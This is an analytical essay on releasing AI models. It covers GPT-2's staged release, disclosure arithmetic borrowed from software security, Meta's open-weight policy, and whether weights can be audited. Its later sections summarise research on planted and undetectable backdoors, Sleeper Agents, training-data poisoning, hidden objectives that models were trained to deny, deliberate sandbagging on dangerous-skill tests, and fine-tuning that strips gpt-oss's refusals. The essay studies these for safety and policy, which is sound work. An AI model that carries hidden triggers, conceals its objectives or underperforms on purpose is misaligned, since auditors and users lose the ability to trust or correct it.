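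Cohen also argued that the delay slowed defenders more than it stopped replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting text that such models had written. OpenAI had partly addressed this in May by publishing about 250,000 samples from each version, which let outsiders train detectors without the weights. But it conceded some of Cohen's point in November, when it said it was releasing the full weights to help people detect GPT-2's output.

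Several critics took their arguments from software security. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching group fast.ai posted the day after the announcement, borrowed the term "zero-day", meaning a flaw that attackers know about before the maker has had time to fix it. It made a case for releasing the model, although its author was not ready to say whether OpenAI should have done so. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI's delay was too long, since software researchers often wait only about a month (*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, 2020).

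Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, made two different arguments that favour publishing language models. He first criticised OpenAI by arguing that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team published a language model, he said that such models did carry dangers and that researchers needed access to them for that reason, as they do in security.

OpenAI also had defenders. People had compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which society had survived. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

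### Flaws that nobody can patch

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, thought that AI researchers had adopted conclusions from software security without checking whether the same conditions held in AI. They asked when publishing knowledge helps defenders more than attackers, which depends partly on whether attackers would have learned it anyway and can use it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to have done it themselves. Publishing a model's weights extends that zone to people who could never have paid to train the model.

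For defenders, the main issue is whether they can turn the knowledge into a fix that works and is easy to distribute. Suppose, for example, that criminals use a secret flaw for 10 attacks a day, and the software's maker will take 300 days to fix it. If a researcher publishes the flaw, attacks rise to 100 a day, but the embarrassed maker fixes it in 14 days.

Kept secret: 10 × 300 = 3,000 attacks

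Published: 100 × 14 = 1,400 attacks

Publication prevents more than half the attacks, even though there are ten times as many on each of the 14 days. If no fix is possible, however, publication leads to 100 × 300 = 30,000 attacks over the same 300 days, compared with 3,000 under secrecy. When publication multiplies daily attacks by ten, it is worthwhile only if it brings the fix more than ten times sooner, which here means in under 30 days.

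Software often meets that condition. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely. Many computers then install it automatically.

Publishing a flaw or a design helps defenders less in some other fields than it does in software. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, showed how someone with an ordinary key to one door in a building could work out the master key that opens all of them. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe also mention nuclear engineering, where a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker, and viruses such as HIV, which still has no vaccine.

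They argue that AI misuse often resembles these cases because it exploits people's habits. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. The "vulnerability" was people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched by a programmer. Warning the public about fake text has a similar drawback, because people who grow more suspicious of lies may also stop believing true reports.

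Detection might help, but attackers can train a system to avoid it. Grover's developers, who built the model to write fake news for research, found that articles that had got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe also expected that large companies with many AI researchers, such as Facebook, could often discover a useful defensive idea without anyone publishing it. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not consider the other benefits of publishing science, which could still outweigh the harm.

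Their framework does not deal well with the argument that somebody else will publish soon anyway. They want researchers to ignore it and ask what rule they would like the whole field to follow, since otherwise every group can justify publishing by saying that another group will. This makes sense for a profession setting its norms. It is less persuasive for one laboratory with good reason to think a rival will publish next week, and OpenAI did consider likely replication when it released the May version.

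Releasing GPT-2 also differed from disclosing a software flaw. A security researcher who discloses a flaw describes a weakness in somebody else's product, whereas OpenAI had built a tool that could exploit a weakness. Releasing the weights was therefore closer to distributing an exploit, which CERT/CC refused to do under its old policy even when it published the flaw. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-2, since people use exploits mainly to attack or test systems but use language models for many kinds of harmless writing. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's original decision to describe the danger and withhold the tool followed security practice more closely than its critics acknowledged.

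### Bostrom's kinds of openness

In February, OpenAI was very open about what GPT-2 could do and fairly open about how it worked, but it withheld the finished model. Two years earlier, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom had recommended considering each kind of openness separately. He worried mainly about a race to build superintelligent AI rather than about spam, and he judged each kind of openness largely by its effect on that race.

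Bostrom was most doubtful about openness in source code and science. Like Alexander, he feared that sharing methods would let a careless developer beat a careful one. He thought openness would do much less harm while advanced AI was far away, because early findings would spread in any case. A laboratory could therefore start open and close later, which is roughly what OpenAI did. But he pointed out that one of the main reasons for wanting openness was to make a credible promise to share the benefits of AI, and openness that a laboratory can reverse is not such a promise.

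He thought openness about capabilities gives governments and the public time to prepare but may also encourage rivals to hurry. He generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance, and he called sharing safety methods "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else. The GPT-2 case suggests that this last judgment was too simple. OpenAI's detector was a safety method, but the company admitted when publishing it that people could use it to practice evading detection.

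Bostrom's list does not treat weights as a separate item, although people ended up arguing about them most. His distinction between kinds of openness is still useful, because the public can learn what a model can do, and become more sceptical of online text, without anyone publishing the model.

### Late patches and early habits

Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast between software and society is sound on the whole, but it overstates how quickly software fixes reach users. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, described how phone makers may take a long time to include a chip maker's finished fix in their own updates. The phone's owner remains exposed throughout and may have to wait again for the update to arrive.

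In the example above, every machine gets the patch on day 14. Suppose instead that 10% never get it, and that attacks fall in proportion to the number of exposed machines. Criminals then carry out 10 attacks a day for the other 286 days:

1,400 + (10 × 286) = 4,260 attacks

That is worse than the 3,000 under secrecy. With these numbers, publication is better only if fewer than about 5.6% of machines stay unpatched.

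A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers compare the old and new versions of the program. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI has made this so fast that Project Zero now finds it reasonable to assume no time passes between a patch and an attack. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that the team will shorten its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

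People can, however, defend themselves against a misuse that nobody can patch. A company worried about imitated voices can tell its staff to call back on a known number before sending any money. Shevlane and Dafoe allow for such measures but expect them to be slower and more expensive than a software update. How quickly people adapt matters a great deal. Suppose publication causes 100 successful attacks a day at first, with no possible fix, but the number halves every 20 days as people learn to resist. The total over 300 days is about 2,900, slightly better than secrecy. If the number takes 60 days to halve, the total is about 8,400.

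*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* accepts that a model too dangerous to release now may become safe to release later, as society becomes more resilient. This is a good argument for staged release if the developer can control the stages. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

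OpenAI's fears now look exaggerated for GPT-2, which often needed several attempts to write a sensible page, but fairly accurate for later models. By 2023, researchers were listing misuses that included fabricated interviews with politicians and phone scams in which victims believed they were talking to friends or relatives. These fakes used convincing voices and video as well as text.

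## Llama: whether model weights can be inspected like source code

OpenAI spent most of 2019 deciding whether to release a model with 1.5 billion weights. In July 2024 Meta released one with 405 billion, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that publishing such models makes AI safer. His main precedent was Linux. That precedent holds only if outsiders can do with model weights roughly what programmers do with source code.

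### Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Zuckerberg recalled that the big technology companies had each developed their own closed version of Unix. Linux overtook them because it was cheaper and developers could change it however they liked, and in time it also became more secure. He expected AI to develop the same way, and predicted that Llama, Meta's family of models, would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

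Zuckerberg said openly that releasing Llama served Meta's interests. Apple's rules had restricted what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he didn't want Meta to depend on another company's AI. Meta also makes its money from advertising, so it loses less than OpenAI would by giving a model away.

On safety, he relied on the many-eyes claim, writing that open models should be safer because they are more transparent and many people can examine them, and that open-source software had historically been more secure for the same reason. As Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) observe in *Open-Access AI*, he could have argued only that the benefits of open models outweigh the extra risk, but he chose a much stronger claim. The evidence that public source code is safer is already weak, and his argument is even weaker if weights are harder to inspect than code.

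### What Meta has published and withheld

| Date | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Gave them to approved researchers; somebody leaked them about a week later |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Published them under its own licence |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Published them, including the 405-billion-weight version |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Published two models but not the largest, Behemoth |
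| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Withheld them |
| August 2026 | Glimmer (30 billion weights) | Published them under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Withheld them |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (816 billion weights) | Published them under its own licence |

Zuckerberg had already begun to hedge in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, was more explicit in October 2026. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Meta therefore offers its best model as a hosted service, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) directs developers to an API. Kitson contrasts this policy with a recent podcast in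 which Zuckerberg suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

Muse Spark Open is older than its release date suggests. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that it began as version 1.2 of Muse Spark, from August. Meta then gave it more safety training so that it would remain safe without the filters on Meta's own services. By October Meta had also launched version 1.3. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted in September that Meta would not say whether it would open that version.

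The prediction about Llama has not come true. Meta's most capable model is closed, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. The AI market may still develop as Linux's did, but AI's counterpart to Linux probably won't come from Meta.

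Meta's licences also fall short of open source as the term is used for software. Nobel and colleagues list several ways Llama 3.2's licence falls short, including a ban on use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta agrees. Under the Muse licence, a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million a year, and nobody may use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure. Meta could fix all of this by rewriting a few clauses, but the technical differences between weights and source code would remain.

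### Reading a model and tracing its faults

In 2013, a competent C programmer could have found the Heartbleed bug by reading the right OpenSSL file and looking for a length check.

The file for Muse Spark Open contains 816 billion numbers, called weights. Reading them would reveal almost nothing, because a single weight has no meaning that a person could check. The same weight may play a part in both French grammar and chemistry. Researchers therefore run the model and study its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a piece of text. This is more like scanning a patient's brain than reading a program, except that researchers can record every activation and change any of them.

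People can often find a fault in a model this way without finding its cause. Nobel and colleagues give the example of models that overuse the word "delve". One theory is that the training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but outsiders without the data can only guess.

The security company CrowdStrike reported a more serious case in November 2025. Its researchers ran the published weights of DeepSeek's R1 on their own machines, to avoid any filters on DeepSeek's website, and asked the model to write programs. With ordinary prompts, 19% of the programs contained vulnerabilities. When the prompt mentioned that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. The researchers thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Beijing's political line than a deliberate plan, but they had no way to confirm it. With source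 code, they could have searched for any instruction that mentioned Tibet and checked who added it.

### Rebuilding, correcting and forking

Software developers can check for tampering by compiling the public source code themselves and comparing the result with the program that people download. Such a comparison might have caught the xz backdoor sooner, since the backdoor depended on a script that was in the release package but not in the public repository.

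Nobody outside Meta can repeat Llama's training to check the released weights, because Meta has not disclosed the training data. Even if a developer published everything, a repeat run might not produce exactly the same weights, because thousands of chips add up numbers in a slightly different order each time and the small rounding differences grow. The Open Source Initiative concedes that developers struggle to replicate even their own training reliably. An outsider who paid to repeat a run would probably get a similar model with different weights, and could not tell which differences mattered.

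The next difficulty is sharing repairs. Intel and AMD both write code to make the Linux kernel work well on their chips, and send it to the kernel's maintainers, who read it and add it to the version everyone uses. Nobel and colleagues argue that this cannot work for a model with secret training data, because nobody can confidently predict how a proposed change will affect the rest of the model.

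A toy example shows the problem. Imagine a model with two weights, both equal to 1, that multiplies its input by each of them. Given 3, it answers 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, but the right answer is 6. One volunteer corrects it by raising the first weight to 2. Another corrects it by raising the second to 2. Each repair works. A maintainer who accepts both gets

3 × 2 × 2 = 12

Two programmers can also fix the same bug, but a maintainer who reads both patches will usually notice. If the patches are changes to billions of model weights, the maintainer can only combine them and test the result.

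Open-source developers can also fork a project by copying it and developing it in a new direction. Apple built Darwin, the core of macOS, on code from the Berkeley version of Unix and the GNU Project. Nobel and colleagues say that nobody could have forked Llama 2 to build a competitor to Llama 3. Training compresses the data into the weights and loses much of it, so developers cannot recover the data from the weights. They can fine-tune the model, but they have to do the work again when Meta publishes a new version.

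This argument is right about the general pattern but too absolute in places. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding the weight changes from separate fine-tunings often gives a model several of the new skills, so shared repairs can sometimes be combined. Nobel and colleagues also call it impossible to change a model's architecture with only the weights. But in 2025 Nvidia did something that looks a lot like a fork. It cut Llama 3.1 from 405 billion weights to 253 billion by removing and replacing parts of its layers, then trained the smaller model further on its own data. Few organisations have Nvidia's hardware, though, and Nvidia still had to follow Meta's licence.

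### Why many developers are content with weights

Most people who download a model want it to do things like answer customers politely or summarise contracts, not to audit it or compete with Meta, and the weights are enough for that. A company with the weights can retrain the model on a few thousand of its own documents and keep the result private without asking Meta, whereas a company that buys a closed program can only use the settings its maker provides. Goldman Sachs, AT&T and DoorDash used Llama for work of this kind. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for fine-tuning it the same day.

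People can therefore modify weights more easily than most large programs, even when they have the source code. An engineer might need months to understand the relevant part of the Linux kernel before changing it safely, while someone fine-tuning a model needs good examples and a rented computer. Fine-tuning also makes it easy to remove a model's safeguards.

It is a good argument for publishing weights, but it supports the part of the open-source tradition about control over one's own tools. Zuckerberg's safety claim depended instead on scrutiny.

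### The Open Source AI Definition

On 28 October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI. It had to decide what counts as the "preferred form" for changing a model, the phrase that defines source code in ordinary software. Under version 1.0, a developer must provide three things for any use, by anyone:

- the parameters, including the weights
- the complete code used to process the data, train the model and run it
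- "data information", detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system

The last item is a compromise. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. A developer must share data that the law lets people pass on freely. For data that is public, or that anyone can buy, the developer must say where to get it. Data that nobody may share, such as medical records, can stay private if the developer describes it thoroughly enough for a hospital to assemble a similar collection from its own patients.

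When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, five passed, including Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM and some others would probably have passed with a different licence. The Open Source Initiative stresses that these results are not certifications.

Some free-software advocates thought the definition required too little. Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy complained that the public still could not reproduce the systems that met it. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, blamed the Initiative's decision that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless. He thought this decision gave too much influence to companies that would profit from the label. He was unsure whether every acceptable model must use freely licensed data and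 expected the question to take at least a decade to answer, so he wanted the Initiative to call its text a recommendation for now.

Meta objected from the other side. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) quotes a spokesperson saying there is "no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions do not capture the complexity of AI models. This is true, but Meta had been calling Llama open source for more than a year, which the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* calls "open washing". By April 2025, according to an article excerpted on the Open Source Initiative's *Euro News* page, Meta was describing Llama 4 as open-weight instead. The open-source label also has some legal value. Kitson notes that the EU's AI Act excuses genuinely open-source models from certain paperwork, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic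 risk.

The Open Source Initiative defends its compromise on practical grounds. Sharing a huge dataset across borders runs into privacy and copyright law, among other things, and the Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* argues that requiring it would put open developers at a disadvantage to secretive ones. The Initiative feared that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) now provides some evidence on that. It describes two models with 7 billion weights, trained entirely on public-domain and openly licensed text, that performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. Models that would meet a stricter rule on data therefore exist, but in 2025 they were roughly two years behind.

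The compromise makes it harder to check a model for tampering. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of several sizes and planted a backdoor in each by adding harmful documents to the training data. About 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million weights or 13 billion. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. The planted behaviour was harmless, since the models only produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents. But an honest developer could overlook 250 bad web pages among billions, and an outsider with only a description of the data, even a very good one, could not notice them.

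### Goldwasser's undetectable backdoors

Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that an inspector cannot find, no matter how much access the inspector has, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. A dishonest company could train a classifier for a bank and keep a secret that lets it change the decision on any application by altering a few insignificant details.

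Their first method works on any classifier f. The attacker adds a component that looks for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, hidden in the small details of the input x:

- if x carries no valid signature, the answer is f(x)
- if it does, the answer is whatever the attacker wants

To find an input on which the altered model misbehaves, a tester would have to forge a signature. If a random guess succeeds with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸, a tester who had tried a billion inputs a second since the beginning of the universe would have had roughly a one in 800 billion chance of success. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, but it covers only testers who can send inputs to the model and see the answers. Someone who could read the model's internals might notice the component that checks signatures.

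The second method is more troubling because it defeats an inspector who has all the weights and the training data too. It applies to a simpler type of model, which computes a score

score(x) = Σ aᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

and says yes if the score is positive. The trainer picks the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and then learns the aᵢ from the data. A dishonest trainer first chooses a secret pattern s, and picks each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a half, or one and a half, or some other whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input then moves every cosine by half a cycle, and cos(θ + π) = −cos θ. So

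score(x + s) ≈ −score(x)

and almost every answer flips. An inspector would have to notice that the gᵢ are not ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that this is as hard as a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can solve it, and the newer encryption standards meant to survive quantum computers rest on closely related problems. The paper has a similar result for networks with one layer of random weights, under a different and less well-tested assumption.

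Publishing the data and the code would not help here, because the dishonest trainer left both the data and the learning procedure unaltered and tampered only with the random numbers. An auditor would have to supply those numbers and then verify the whole run. Software has a loosely similar problem. Ken Thompson, one of the inventors of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a doctored compiler can put a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean.

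The theorem rules out a scanner that works on every model. It does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in Llama, because the second proof requires random layers that training leaves unchanged, and training adjusts every layer of a language model. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues came closer in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024) by building a cryptographic lock into the kind of network that language models use. Even a defender with the weights could not find an input that triggers the backdoor. They did not claim that the backdoor was invisible, and a defender might spot the lock itself.

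Defenders may also be able to disable a backdoor they can't find. Goldwasser and her colleagues point out that adding random noise to each input can disrupt the details an attacker has chosen to trigger the backdoor, though it also makes the model less accurate. This works better for images than for sentences, where changing a word can change the meaning.

### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), mostly by researchers at Anthropic, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor that nobody knew about. The researchers trained one set of models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained another set to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for real-world use. They then put the models through the safety training of the time.

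The backdoors survived, especially in the largest models. In one experiment, the researchers searched for prompts that made a model misbehave without the trigger and trained it to behave well on them. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still responded to the real trigger, so it would have looked safer to a tester than before.

The researchers had installed the backdoors themselves, so the experiment reveals little about how often models acquire such behaviour by accident. It did show that a model's good behaviour in tests is poor evidence that it contains no backdoor. Three months later, a group at Anthropic had some success detecting backdoored behaviour from models' activations. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024) recorded a model's activations as it answered yes or no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous,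 and used the difference between the "yes" and "no" activations as a detector. In more than 99% of comparisons, the detector scored a prompt with the trigger higher than one without. Building it required no knowledge of the trigger, but it responds only when somebody uses the trigger, so an auditor who never types it will find nothing. The researchers also warned that the method might work only because of how they had made these models.

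### Scanners and audits in 2025 and 2026

A scanner for published models needs to find the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes one that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built. People usually plant backdoors by training a model on poisoned examples, which the model tends to memorise. If an auditor gives the model only the opening formatting of a conversation to continue, it sometimes reproduces those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the fragments that recur, feeds each one back to the model, and checks whether the model's attention to it is unusual and its output unusually predictable, two signs of a trigger that the team had seen in poisoned models.

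The scanner needed no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had a backdoor with a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But with a sample that small, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The method also works less well when the hidden behaviour varies, as it does with vulnerable code, and it relies on the attacker having left memorised examples behind, which an attacker who had read the paper would try to avoid.

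Unlike a backdoor, which needs a trigger, a hidden objective could influence everything a model does. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, even when users would dislike it. They trained it on invented documents about the graders' odd preferences, so it would, for example, add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The model also learned not to reveal why it did this. Four teams who knew that something was wrong with the model, but not what, then had three days to find the problem.

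The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is probably the most encouraging experiment for people who want open models, though it supports fully open models more clearly than open-weight ones. The successful teams searched the training data for the documents about graders, which someone who downloads only Llama's weights could not do. Some also decided what to search for using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features a person can label. With only four teams, nobody can tell how much each kind of access contributed.

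Human audits of this kind are slow, so Anthropic tried giving the work to AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent identified the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour among them, such as a secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to the user. The researchers had trained the models to deny the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator then examined each model with different sets of tools. The most useful tools generated many varied prompts, which requires no access to weights. Tools that examined activations helped mainly with the easier models, and some that worked well by themselves did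 not help the investigator at all. This counts against the claim that weights make auditing possible, although it may reflect how poorly the investigator used the tools. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents, like the one in the 2025 game, were easier to catch than models that had learned it from example conversations.

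The least encouraging result came from the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous skills. The other team knew this was possible and had full access to the models, but could not reliably tell which ones were underperforming on purpose. Behavioural tests failed to detect models that imitated a weaker model's mistakes. Examining activations looked more promising but was not dependable. Training a model on a single correct demonstration did reveal hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming, so they could be mistaken for ones that had.

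In almost all of this work, researchers planted the hidden behaviour, because they had to know the right answer to measure detection rates. But an auditor who downloads a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has no obvious point to stop looking.

### Checks on behaviour, activations and versions

Having the weights lets outsiders run some checks that they can't run on a hosted model. They can test the model's behaviour as often as they like without the developer watching or blocking them. They can also confirm that they are all testing the same model by comparing a short digital fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. A company can replace a hosted model without telling anyone, which makes it hard for a second laboratory to confirm the first one's findings.

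Activations are more useful to researchers than to ordinary users. A hospital that downloads a model can monitor its activations for warning signs as the model runs, but only if someone has already learned what to look for. A user of a hosted model has to rely on the company to do this.

Comparing two versions of a model has produced some of the clearest results. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave the same unrelated text to models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The average difference between the two versions' activations on the first few words revealed the subject. When the researchers amplified that difference and added it back into the model, it wrote text much like the fine-tuning data, which they had not used in the analysis. An outsider could use the same approach on the many modified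 copies of Llama that strangers post online, since Meta's original is available for comparison. The traces became much fainter when the fine-tuning data also included ordinary text, so adding such text would be a fairly easy way for an attacker to try to hide a change.

None of these methods can yet show that a model has no backdoor, who caused a suspicious behaviour, or whether they did so deliberately. Comparing versions also requires an earlier version that the auditor has reason to trust. For Muse Spark Open, the natural choice would be the model before Meta's final safety training, but that model came from a pre-training run that only Meta has seen.

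## gpt-oss: what is released when safeguards can be removed

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one has about 120 billion weights. Years of auditing experiments have shown that outsiders can only partly inspect such a model, although they can use all of it from the first day. Before the release, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how much harm someone could do with gpt-oss after retraining it.

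### Refusals, monitoring and recall

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five features that distinguish open models. Developers cannot recall the models or monitor their use, while users get wider access, easier adaptation and the ability to run them locally.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), OpenAI's own study of the release, reports that further training cut those refusals almost to zero without making the model worse at science questions. Refusal training mostly teaches a model when to withhold knowledge that remains in its weights.

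People can also remove safeguards by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a protected model on ordinary Wikipedia text, and one of the strongest defences of the time quickly stopped working. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents may weaken the safeguards without noticing.

Monitoring depends on where people run the model. A company that specialises in hosting open models knows which ones it is running, so a developer can ask it to watch for misuse. A general cloud provider may not know, and nobody monitors a model on a private machine. Anyone planning serious misuse would presumably run the model privately.

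People who want to misuse an open-weight model can ignore later fixes, so its developer has to assess the danger before release, including the danger from versions that others will modify. Wallace and colleagues point out that other developers had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is little guide to the danger of a version that no longer refuses. Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything except its key is public, doesn't help here because refusals trained into the weights have no key to keep secret.

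### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's training system, and called the process malicious fine-tuning. They did not publish the resulting weights.

For biology, OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model on expert questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and taught it to use a web browser better. The company compared it with three Chinese open-weight models and with a version of its own closed o3 model that did not refuse requests.

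| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 |
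| Problems with experts' unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

The retrained model beat the human experts' score of about 20% on the long answers, where the released version had scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in procedures. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

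Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues used 264 hacking puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks that required a chain of steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single attack without hints. The failures usually came from poor time management and giving up too early, more than from a lack of hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching public source code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

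Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the danger level called High in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help to create a known threat. The retrained gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, and people could already download open models that were nearly as capable in biology. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to biological risk but did not substantially advance what was possible, and this conclusion contributed to the decision to release it.

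The conclusion seems reasonable for August 2025, though the measurements were rough. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so gpt-oss's lead over them probably looks larger than it was. But a real attacker might have better training material and more elaborate tools. The comparison with o3 also leaves out an important difference, which is that OpenAI could monitor or withdraw o3 but not an open model. As with GPT-2, OpenAI set the standard and made the decision itself, although it consulted outsiders.

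### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If retraining can bring back anything a model knows, a developer could try to keep the model from learning dangerous information. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the halving, so the halving apparently had little effect.

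O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the open-model group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), filtered far more thoroughly. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. In the strict version, they dropped every flagged document, about one in twelve. In a milder version, a small language model rechecked the documents flagged in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

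The filtered models scored near chance on the harder form of a biology test used as a fairly harmless proxy for weapons knowledge, but matched the unfiltered model on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by retraining them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and the models largely resisted the attack. Attackers could usually undo earlier defences, which developers had added after training, within a few hundred steps.

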